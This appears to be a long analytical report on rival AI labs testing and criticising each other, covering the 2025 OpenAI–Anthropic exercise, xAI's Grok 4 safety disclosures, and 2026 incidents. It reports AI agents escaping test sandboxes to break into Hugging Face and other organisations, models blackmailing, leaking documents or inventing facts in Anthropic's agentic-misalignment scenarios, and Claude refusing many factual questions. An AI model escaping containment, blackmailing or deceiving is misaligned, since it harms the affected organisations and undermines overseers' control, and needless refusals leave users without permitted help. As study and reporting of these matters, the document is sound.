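| OpenAI's models sometimes leak evidence of wrongdoing | Probably new | Anthropic knew to look for it because Claude did it |
| o3 and Sonnet 4 give in to different arguments | New | Needed models from both companies |
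| Claude refuses many factual questions | New comparison, partly an artefact | OpenAI's models rarely refused, but none of them could look anything up |
| Claude scores lower on the main jailbreak test | Mostly an artefact | The automated grader misread many of Claude's refusals |
| GPT-4o and o3 fail to use tools correctly | Artefact | Anthropic used a set-up built for Claude |

### What the tests themselves produced

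Some results were artefacts of how a company ran a test. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in a text-only set-up that it had built and optimised for Claude, without the special channel that OpenAI provides for tools such as file search. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all conversations, and in a somewhat larger share of those where they tried to use one. Most often, a model claimed to be using a tool and then ended its turn without doing so.

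Someone who didn't know about the set-up might have taken this for lying. Bowman and colleagues recognised the cause and disclosed it. They think it makes the tests of deception harder to interpret but does not much affect the results on misuse or sycophancy. A less scrupulous competitor could have published the same transcripts as evidence of dishonesty, and few customers would have been able to tell that this was misleading.

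OpenAI's grader had a similar problem. It recognised blunt refusals but often marked a model down for responding to a harmful request with a safe answer. In one example, a landlord asked for a professional way to turn away families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused and passed, but Opus 4 failed for explaining how to screen tenants lawfully and equally. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude, which gave this kind of answer more often than OpenAI's models did.

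To keep its main comparison fair, OpenAI left out a separate kind of instruction that its models accept from the software developer, because Claude had no equivalent. This made OpenAI's own models look less robust than they could be in real products. When the instructions were included, o3 scored above 0.98 on the tutoring test and GPT-4.1 scored above 0.75.

### Why the exercise can't rank the companies

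Both companies warned readers against precise comparisons, and the choice of test questions is a good reason to avoid them. People working for OpenAI had found many of the questions by attacking OpenAI's models, and OpenAI then reused them on Claude. Suppose 10% of possible attacks work on each of two models, and whether an attack works on one is unrelated to whether it works on the other. If a tester tries 1,000 attacks on the first model and keeps the 100 that succeed, only about 10 of those will work on the second. The second model will look ten times as robust although it is equally weak.

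OpenAI acknowledged that, for this reason, it had expected Claude to do well on these questions. The same bias could have favoured Claude in the scheming tests, because OpenAI had developed nearly all of them against its own smaller reasoning models, but the two companies' models did about equally well. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios were biased against Claude because Anthropic designed them around Claude's known problems. A fairer method would be to collect equal numbers of attacks that work on each company's models and run all of them on every model.

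Anthropic's automated auditor tested Claude with extended reasoning switched off, while o3 and o4-mini always reason, so its comparison of o3 and Claude is partly a comparison of models with and without reasoning. This may have put Claude at a disadvantage, but OpenAI's tests suggest it could also have helped. In those tests, Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on, and Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin on the tutoring test.

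Common methods would remove some of these problems. OpenAI said after the exercise that standard test set-ups would make future rounds easier, and suggested that government institutes could help provide them. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI called on the United States to lead work on international standards, including shared benchmarks for judging whether safeguards are good enough. However, companies that use the same benchmarks could also miss the same problems.

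### The agreement that lawyers discussed in 2026

The 2025 exercise committed neither company to a second round. On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two had discussed a legally binding agreement to keep testing each other. Other news organizations repeated the report and agree on the main terms. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models to look for weaknesses and hidden dangers, and neither would keep the other's data. The agreement would exclude unreleased models, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary.

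They disagree about what happened next:

- Rai described the companies as negotiating, and so did Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*.
- SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, from a South Korean broadcaster, put the talks in the past. Lawyers were finalising the agreement early in the year, and a person who knew about the talks said it was unclear whether the companies had concluded it before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.
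- Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

The sources better support describing the talks as past than as ongoing. The Information wrote in its headline that the companies "neared" a deal, and the Chinese summary dates the discussions to earlier in the year, although its headline describes them as ongoing. Ehsan's claim that the deal died is weaker than it sounds, because he was writing for an investment site and relied on a podcast's summary of the reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. These accounts establish at most that the lawyers came close to a deal, and none of them reports a signed contract.

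Ehsan suggests why a company might walk away. A tester learns where its competitor's model fails, which is commercially valuable, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. Once a competitor has warned a company in writing about a danger, anyone harmed later could also use the warning in court. Elon Musk has said a company that released a model after such a warning would face "enormous" liability.

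These reasons are Ehsan's own, and not all of them fit the reported terms. Both companies' models were already on sale, so the agreement would have revealed little that a determined customer couldn't learn, unless the companies again relaxed their filters. The promise not to keep data would also have limited copying. But if that promise covered the models' answers, a tester would have found it harder to prove its findings later.

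The fear of liability is more convincing. But a written warning creates legal risk mainly for a company that ignores it, so the fear that discourages companies from signing would also encourage them to act on what the tester found. Ehsan argues that the first company to accept such testing takes on a risk that others avoid, and that a rule covering every company would remove this disadvantage. He also warns that if two leading companies certify each other, smaller ones could find it harder to compete, without anyone becoming much safer.

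Even a signed agreement would not have let Anthropic examine the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. Testing under such an agreement might still have revealed related tendencies in models already on sale. It would also have been harder for either company to stop the testing after an embarrassing result.

### Musk's proposal to test models before release

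Musk would go further than OpenAI and Anthropic did. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that in July 2026 Musk suggested the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. His September proposal for competitors to test one another's models before release would cover xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies. He compared this to having competitors mark a company's homework. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, he admitted the method would be imperfect but thought it far more likely to find problems. He also said his competitors had not agreed to it.

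If eight companies each tested one model from every other company, each round would require 56 separate evaluations, and with nine companies it would require 72. OpenAI and Anthropic carried out two in 2025, and Anthropic still found that coordinating directly took substantial logistical effort. It expected such exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing.

Musk's proposal could work with fewer tests if two randomly chosen competitors examined each new model. Eight models would then need 16 evaluations, and fewer competitors would learn about each unreleased model. Random selection would also make it harder for two companies to agree to go easy on each other.

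| Arrangement | Models open to the competitor | What it depends on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing through an ordinary account | Released models, normally with filters on | The developer's terms of service | Anthropic has published results on OpenAI's models |
| The 2025 exercise | Released models, with some filters relaxed | Both companies' consent | Both published in August 2025 |
| The agreement discussed in 2026 | Commercial models only | A binding contract, with no data kept | No reported signature |
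| Musk's proposal | Models awaiting release | Agreement among eight or nine companies | Competitors had not agreed by September 2026 |

None of these would give a competitor the access that embedded evaluators received in November 2026. According to ITPro, OpenAI said it would show those evaluators source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other things, depending on the assessment.

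### Testing a competitor without its help

A company doesn't need an agreement to test a model that anyone can buy. In a 2025 study of agentic misalignment, Anthropic put its own and other developers' models into fictional situations where they could choose to blackmail someone, leak confidential documents or, in a deliberately unrealistic case, deny an enemy emergency medical care. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sometimes did each of these things.

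Overall, GPT-4.1 behaved harmfully about as often as Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet models, and GPT-4o did so about as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 or slightly less often. Anthropic had to change the scenarios for OpenAI's reasoning models, so their results are not comparable with the others. In the changed version, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

Models that avoided blackmail often misbehaved in other ways. For example, o3 sometimes invented facts that served its own purposes. The blackmail rate alone therefore understates how often models misbehaved. Bowman and colleagues advise reading the results as proof that all the models will do such things in some circumstances, not as a measure of which company's models are worse.

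If Anthropic had reported only OpenAI's results, readers would have suspected it of attacking a competitor. Including its own models made it harder for Anthropic to choose a test just because OpenAI failed it, and showed that the problem was common to the industry.

Testing without permission has disadvantages, however. The developer doesn't relax its filters for an outsider, so the outsider sees something closer to what customers get, but it may not be able to tell whether the model behaved well or a filter blocked a bad answer. It also has no one at the developer to explain that a strange result came from using the wrong set-up. In the 2025 exercise, the companies could correct each other before they published.

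Shared tools make up for some of this. Anthropic released the materials for its agentic misalignment study and worked on releasing its automated auditor, so that other developers and independent researchers could run the tests themselves. It described this as more scalable than direct cooperation. A developer can then run a competitor's test on its own model, which it knows best how to set up, and outsiders can repeat the test to check the result.

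Automated tests are also quick enough for small groups to use. Anthropic's second auditor ran 50 times on each model at about half an hour per run, or 25 hours per model. Testing all six models would take about 150 hours if done one run at a time, and much less in parallel. Reading the transcripts properly would probably take people longer. A developer can train its next model to pass a published test, so public tools become less useful unless someone keeps inventing new scenarios.

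### When a competitor closes the account

All of these tests require access to the model. In August 2025, after finishing its tests, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* explained that OpenAI had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service by letting its programmers use Claude while building new GPT models. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for safety evaluations, and the two companies published the results of their joint exercise later that month.

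The exception shows that companies in a commercial dispute can still protect safety testing. But Anthropic granted it, could presumably withdraw it, and would decide what counted as a safety test. Safety tests are hard to separate from tests done for other purposes, because a company that measures how often Claude refuses dangerous requests can use the results to warn the public, improve its own model's refusals, or advertise its own model as more helpful.

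A developer that wanted to avoid bad publicity could use the same power unfairly. It could close the account of a competitor that kept finding faults and accuse the competitor of copying its model. Other people could still run the competitor's published tests, but they might not be as good as its researchers at inventing new ones. A contract would make this harder if it protected access for safety testing and let someone outside both companies settle disputes about what the tester was doing.

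## Whether competitors' criticism and disclosures change a company's conduct

A developer can criticise a competitor without a contract or an account that the competitor could close. In July 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised Elon Musk's company xAI for releasing a model without a safety report. xAI published one six weeks later, but it also faced new European rules and had missed its own deadline, so the criticism explains only part of its decision. A disclosure had a clearer effect a year later, when OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days after that, Anthropic began searching its own records and found three break-ins it had missed.

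### Grok 4 arrives without a safety report

xAI had already promised more openness than it delivered. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it joined other developers in committing to disclose what its models could do and how it had assessed their risks, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. In February 2025 it published xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), which left most of the important numbers open. The draft's threshold for a test of practical virology, for example, was "X%", with 15% as an illustration. xAI promised an updated version within three months.

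xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4* page for its cloud customers. By then the updated framework was about seven weeks overdue, and the model had no system card. Journalists were already paying attention because an earlier version of Grok had just praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Nolan asked xAI whether a system card existed or ever would, and got no reply.

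Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* that Barak criticized Grok's behavior as well as its missing safety report. He said that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that its "companion mode" amplified the worst existing problems of emotional dependence on chatbots. He named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's DeepSeek as companies that usually publish safety reports.

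Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI "have issues" too, since both had released models before publishing the system cards, but said they at least tested their models and wrote down what they found. In the remarks Al-Sibai quotes, neither man faulted his own employer, though Barak admitted a conflict of interest.

Marks also claimed that xAI did nothing to assess safety before release, which as an outsider he couldn't know. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that this was false and that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, so readers couldn't check either claim.

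### What xAI published

On 20 August xAI released its finished framework and its system card, the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). Some of their contents supported the critics. Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71% on the virology test, on which human experts average 22.1%, and xAI named biology as its area of highest concern. It also admitted that previous generations of Grok would help with serious crimes. xAI reported that with its new safeguards on, Grok 4 answered no more than 1% of plainly harmful questions, even when testers tried to trick it.

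These results describe the product in August. According to AI Lab Watch's blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails in July. The model card gives no dates for its tests, so it doesn't show whether Marks or Hendrycks was right about what xAI did before the release.

In the framework, xAI (2025) set two limits for releasing a model: it must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. MASK compares a model's answer when a lie would be convenient with what it says it believes in a neutral setting. In one example, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Grok 4 met the MASK limit, lying 43% of the time.

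AI Lab Watch called the second limit very silly. MASK measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it towards a particular answer, which has little to do with whether it pursues goals of its own. A model that hid such goals to win trust could easily pass. The limit is also looser than it sounds, because a model only has to lie less than half the time, and the rest of its answers can be evasive as well as honest. The older Grok 2 lied 63% of the time, evaded or had no clear belief 23% of the time, and was honest 14% of the time. If a new model evaded as often as Grok 2 and lied 49% of the time, it would be honest only 28% of the time, and xAI could still release it.

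xAI soon exceeded even this limit. A later addition to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, notes that Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI last updated the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) on 26 August, six days after publishing the framework.

AI Lab Watch also tested xAI's safeguards. About a week after xAI described them, Grok still complied with a plain request for detailed procedures for making the nerve agent sarin. About a week later, it no longer did. The test may have prompted the fix, but xAI never replied to AI Lab Watch's post and could have found the gap itself.

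The same blogger noticed that xAI had edited the card without announcing it. The first version credited the British government's AI Security Institute with tests of Grok 4 and reported its finding that, without safeguards, the model posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other models on the market. Within two days xAI had removed the institute's name and this finding, but kept the claim that third-party tests showed Grok's hacking ability to be below a human professional's. Barak and Marks had complained that there was nothing to read, but after xAI published the card, the close reading came from this blogger, who had no competing model.

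### How much of this the critics caused

xAI published what its critics had asked for after they complained, but other events in the same six weeks may also have influenced it. On 31 July, xAI announced that it would sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect two days later. Signing was voluntary, but a company that refused would lose the legal certainty that the code offers. xAI signed only this chapter, which the European Commission's page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes as concrete practices for managing the risks of the most advanced models. A company that meant to follow the chapter needed a risk framework regardless of what its competitors thought. In the model card, xAI noted that its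 results covered the versions available to customers "including in the EU".

The February draft also shows that xAI had planned a framework months before Barak and Marks spoke up. Their criticism is therefore more likely to have prompted the model card than the framework. xAI had released earlier versions of Grok without a card. But in the summer of 2025 the company also faced press coverage of the Hitler posts and the European deadline, and no one outside it can tell which of the three pressures mattered most.

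xAI's later conduct suggests that the law kept it publishing. It dated its next framework 31 December 2025, one day before California's SB 53 took effect, and stated there that it complied with that law (xAI, 2025). By June 2026, xAI (2026) was using terms from the European code. It also kept issuing model cards, including the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September, the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) the following April. With the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), it published a list of corrections, including some to its self-harm and MASK results. Two researchers' posts from July 2025 may have helped to start this practice, but they are unlikely to explain why it lasted more than a year.

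Barak's complaint about companion mode had a different outcome. xAI's model card has no test of emotional dependence, and Grok still offered AI companions in January 2026. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the chatbot's overall risk "Unacceptable". Acting on the complaint would have meant changing or withdrawing a product that some customers wanted, whereas writing a report takes a few weeks of staff time.

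A company that sells another developer's model can pressure that developer in ways a competitor can't. Microsoft tells its cloud customers that Grok 4 was less aligned in its own evaluations than the other models it sells directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety tests. Customers see this warning when choosing a model, and Microsoft could stop selling Grok.

The new documents did not improve xAI's standing with at least one panel of experts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) ranked it fourth of seven companies, with a D, on 17 July 2025, before it had published either. A year later, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked it seventh of nine, with an F, and its score had fallen from 1.23 to 0.65 out of a possible 4.3. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in its testing and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision.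 The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the institute had added indicators and xAI, for the first time, declined to answer its survey. The panel also leans towards people who worry a great deal about advanced AI, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. The critics of July 2025 may have got xAI to publish, but they had much less success in getting it to test well.

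### Criticism between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic staff gave xAI specific complaints to answer, but people at the two companies tend to be vaguer about each other. In September 2026 a researcher who was resigning from Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to Fortune (2026). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to get there first on the theory that no competitor would be as responsible. He judged that neither company was acting responsibly. His testimony is useful, and someone leaving a company has less reason to flatter it, but OpenAI could hardly prove or disprove a claim about what its employees have internalized.

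That November, Altman admitted that he did not know whether Anthropic was developing AI safely. His statement had the same weakness, because it raised a doubt without giving anyone a fact to investigate.

Outsiders can only partly check criticism of a company's governance. An outside critic, summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, called Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. Anyone can look up who sits on the board, but nobody can know whether the directors would halt a profitable model until they have to decide, so neither side can prove its case.

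The same critic also claimed that Anthropic had used concealed non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and backed down only after the public criticised OpenAI for a similar practice. If that is right, criticism of one company changed the conduct of another that had the same fault and wanted to avoid similar criticism.

| Criticism | Who could check it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
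| Grok 4 has no system card (Barak, Marks) | Anyone | xAI published one after six weeks |
| Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions before answering political questions (Marks, among others) | Anyone with an account | xAI confirmed a version of this and changed the model's instructions |
| Grok gives advice on chemical weapons (Barak) | Anyone with an account | New safeguards by August, with at least one obvious gap |
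| Grok's companion mode amplifies emotional dependence (Barak) | Researchers who study its users | Companions still on offer in January 2026 |
| xAI does nothing to assess safety before release (Marks) | Only xAI | A denial without results |
| OpenAI's staff have not grasped the stakes (former Anthropic researcher) | Nobody outside OpenAI | Nothing specific for OpenAI to correct |
| Anthropic's governance is weak (outside critic) | Partly anyone, but mainly events | Unresolved |

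xAI responded most visibly to complaints that any reader could confirm in a few minutes, since denying them would have looked foolish. Those complaints were also among the cheapest to act on. Changing a model's instructions takes an afternoon, so the pattern may show only that companies fix what is easy to fix.

### Who exposed the break-ins of 2026

The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 started from test environments that competitors couldn't see. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, first made the best-known case public. The company had detected an intruder in its systems that week and concluded that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack, but it did not name a developer.

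Hugging Face wanted to use leading AI models to analyse the attack, but their safety filters blocked work involving malware. It instead used GLM, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). A victim that could use only one developer's models would have had to wait for that developer to relax its filters, and in this case that developer might have been responsible for the attack.

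Five days after the notice, OpenAI and Hugging Face said in a joint statement that OpenAI's models had carried out the attack. During a test, OpenAI had told the models to pursue advanced ways of breaking into systems, and a vulnerability let them reach the internet. OpenAI said the models targeted Hugging Face because it stored the solutions to the test, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*.

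In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments run by outside contractors and gained access to three organisations' real systems. The models were playing a game that required them to find secret text, called a flag, on another machine. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, two of the organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

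| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | The victim | Anthropic, reading old test records with the security firm Irregular |
| Who first told the public | The victim, on 16 July | Anthropic, on 30 July |
| Who named the developer | OpenAI, jointly with the victim, on 21 July | Anthropic, in the same announcement |
| How long the break-in stayed unnoticed | Days at most | About three months in the earliest case |
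| Independent evaluators | Investigated afterwards | METR agreed to review the incidents afterwards |
| Competitors | No part in the discovery | OpenAI's disclosure came two days before the search began |

A victim discovered the first of these break-ins and the developer discovered the others, so no competitor, journalist or government agency found any of them. Google and Meta later confirmed that their models had escaped, but didn't say who noticed first. Their confirmations are weaker evidence of candour if someone else had already found the problem.

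### Whether one disclosure led to the next

Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement and a week after Hugging Face's notice. The notice had disclosed that an AI agent had broken into a company. OpenAI's statement added that the agent came from a developer's own safety test, which gave every other developer that ran similar tests a reason to check its own records. Anthropic cited OpenAI's disclosure in its announcement, and *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, also places the review after that disclosure.

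The search covered 141,006 test runs and found six (about 1 in 23,500) in which a model had broken into something. Spot checks would almost certainly have missed them. But Anthropic finished the search and announced the results within a week of starting, so the amount of work does not explain the delay since April. The more likely reason is that nobody at Anthropic had thought a model in a supposedly closed test might be attacking real companies.

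In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, members of Congress later criticized Anthropic for beginning its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. They asked the company to commit to publishing a complete timeline and METR's findings in full. OpenAI's worse accident had made its conduct an external benchmark for Anthropic's.

Anthropic had other reasons to go public when it did. The Trump administration was about to finish a voluntary framework for regulating advanced AI, and at such a moment a company looks better if it reports its own failure than if a journalist exposes it. This may explain why Anthropic announced the results so quickly, but it explains less well why the review began on 23 July.

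Anthropic encouraged other developers to perform similar reviews. The confirmations from Google and Meta within about two months are consistent with their having taken this advice, but also with reporters and officials asking every developer the same question after hearing two such stories. Lowenstein Sandler cautioned at the end of July that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. By the end of September four companies had made disclosures, which is stronger evidence of a pattern.

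A single AI project with no competitors would also have learned of the accident from Hugging Face's notice, as OpenAI did, because Hugging Face found the intruder without a competitor's help. If the project had several teams running separate tests, one team's accident could prompt the others to search their records. But managers would decide whether to tell the other teams, and they might prefer to keep an embarrassing accident within a small group. Anthropic heard about OpenAI's accident because OpenAI had to explain itself publicly after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

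OpenAI therefore had little choice about disclosing, which makes its statement weak evidence that rivalry encourages honesty. Anthropic had more choice, because at least two of its victims did not know anything had happened, but it told them and then the public. Competition may have made disclosure easier, because after 21 July Anthropic was no longer the first company to admit such an incident.

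## Whether worried employees can take their knowledge to a competitor

Employees usually learn of a danger before customers, competitors or regulators do. The option of working for a competitor can give their objections more weight inside the company. It has done less to inform the public, which has learned more from people who gave up money to speak or who had been fired.

### Leaving and speaking up

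In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organization that is getting worse. Exit means leaving, and voice means complaining in the hope of improving things. Voice carries more weight when managers believe that a critic they ignore will leave.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a researcher wants an extra safety test that would cost her company $3 million in delay, and that losing her would cost it $10 million. If a competitor would hire her, her manager might put the chance that she quits at 40%. Ignoring her then has an expected cost of $4 million, so the manager runs the test. If no other company does such work, quitting means giving up her field, and the manager might put the chance at 10%. Ignoring her then has an expected cost of $1 million, which is less than the cost of the test, so the manager doesn't run it.

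Being able to leave can also make people less likely to push for improvements. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, whose most demanding customers moved their goods to lorries instead of pressing for better service. An AI company could similarly lose its most worried staff to a competitor. On this argument, a single project would at least keep its critics inside, although it would have less reason to listen to them.

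If a single project did all frontier AI training, an employee who left it would find few equivalent jobs. Universities, evaluators and companies that adapt the project's models might hire her, but none of them would train frontier models. If the government classified the work, she still could not discuss it freely after leaving. A company can sue a former employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement, whereas the Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for passing on national defence secrets. A project with two rival laboratories, like Los Alamos and Livermore, would give her somewhere to move, but the same secrecy rules would apply in both.

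### Leaving for a competitor

Murgia writes in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that the employees who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 believed AI needed a more responsible steward. The public learned from the split that insiders disagreed about who should build AI, but got little it could check. No existing competitor suited the employees, so they started one. Founding a competitor would be a crime under a legal monopoly like the one Hausenloy and colleagues propose.

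Jan Leike's departure was more informative because he had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", according to Channel 24's *OpenAI продовжує трясти* (in Ukrainian). He published no documents to support this. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, and Leike joined Anthropic to do similar work. He made the complaint before his new job became public, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic's interest in him made him bolder.

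OpenAI then gave responsibility for safety work to John Schulman, one of its founders. He left for Anthropic in August 2024, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and that OpenAI's leaders were keen to invest in it. OpenAI had lost two leaders of its safety work to the same competitor within three months. The first had complained publicly, but Schulman made no public criticism.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the "right to warn"

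Also in May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, explain that the terms would have barred former staff from criticising OpenAI indefinitely, even on the basis of public facts.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's terms, putting nearly $2 million at risk. After press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them.

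Journalists and a few stubborn former employees achieved this, and no competitor played an obvious part. A competitor could have paid a new recruit for the equity she gave up, but it could not have freed her to speak. Bullock and Arnold also point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so any other developer could still write similar terms.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts while many of the risks they feared were still legal. The letter described what kept insiders quiet but did not identify any particular dangerous model. Because the signatories came from two companies, neither could easily dismiss the letter as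 a quarrel with a few of its own staff, which would have been easier if a single project had employed them all.

In July 2026, over a thousand employees of several companies tried this again on a larger scale, signing a letter that asked for slower development of the most advanced AI.

### A researcher who had tried both companies

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who criticized both OpenAI and Anthropic when he resigned in September 2026, had worked on pre-training at each. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees' shares begin to vest after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He therefore had no shares whose value he might want to protect.

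Coxon wrote publicly that people building AI sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives expressed fears in private that they played down in the press. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. He also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger was still employed at Anthropic when he said this, so some staff there can evidently speak bluntly without leaving.

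Coxon disclosed much less about particular failures. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors but worried about what would happen as the pressure grew.

A competitor was not a solution for him, but because he had worked at both companies, he could compare them, which no employee of a single project could do. His warning also depended on outside evaluators. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in shocked him, and he resigned days later, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Soon afterwards, Amodei and Altman endorsed slowing frontier AI development, though the break-in had already put both under pressure.

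### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in. OpenAI and the three former employees disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

| | What the researcher says | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him it was because of how he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing | All three broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once |
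| Balesni | OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
| Wang | OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which she had asked the company to remove | It had no problem with the access itself |

The dispute grew out of a leak inquiry. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI suspected that the researchers had passed details of its designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR with its investigation. Security staff asked to see their phones and found that some had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted app. Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

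OpenAI says the use of Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has also denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI's research leaders said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, but did not say how. Without those details, outsiders can't tell who is right.

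Balesni and Korbak had campaigned inside OpenAI against designs that let a model reason without writing down its steps, because reading those steps is one of the main ways to catch a model misbehaving. Their dismissal still gave the public useful information. It led newspapers to report their argument, and OpenAI said publicly that preserving the ability to monitor models needs a commitment from the whole industry.

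The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut its ties with METR. It didn't, and METR was among the assessors it named in November. They also feared that colleagues would stop talking frankly to outsiders, which is harder to check. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were already afraid. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi argues that OpenAI can undo this only by showing over time that outspoken staff keep their jobs, because it would have said it supported open dialogue in any case.

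Competition probably made this dispute worse. OpenAI guards its model designs largely because a competitor could copy them, so a conversation with an outside researcher can look like a leak. Anthropic has the same worry, so METR's access there excludes model architectures, which is roughly what the three were arguing about. Moving to Anthropic would not have let them discuss it with METR. A single Western project would have no domestic competitors, but it would still hide its designs from China, probably with harsher penalties for leaks.

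The reports of the dismissals don't mention any of the three joining a competitor. Greenblatt has moved from another non-profit to METR. Evaluators can therefore employ some worried experts, and could still do so if there were only a single project, provided it gave the evaluators access.

### What goes with an employee who moves

A researcher who moves to a competitor still owes her old employer confidentiality. She can use her general skill and judgement, and she can decline to repeat what she thinks was a mistake, but she can't hand over test results or internal messages. Bullock and Arnold accept that some of these limits are reasonable, since a carelessly written whistleblower law could let disgruntled staff take technical secrets to competitors. The new employer may also prefer her to stay quiet, because it sells similar models, may have the same fault she would complain about, and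 risks a lawsuit over anything confidential she says.

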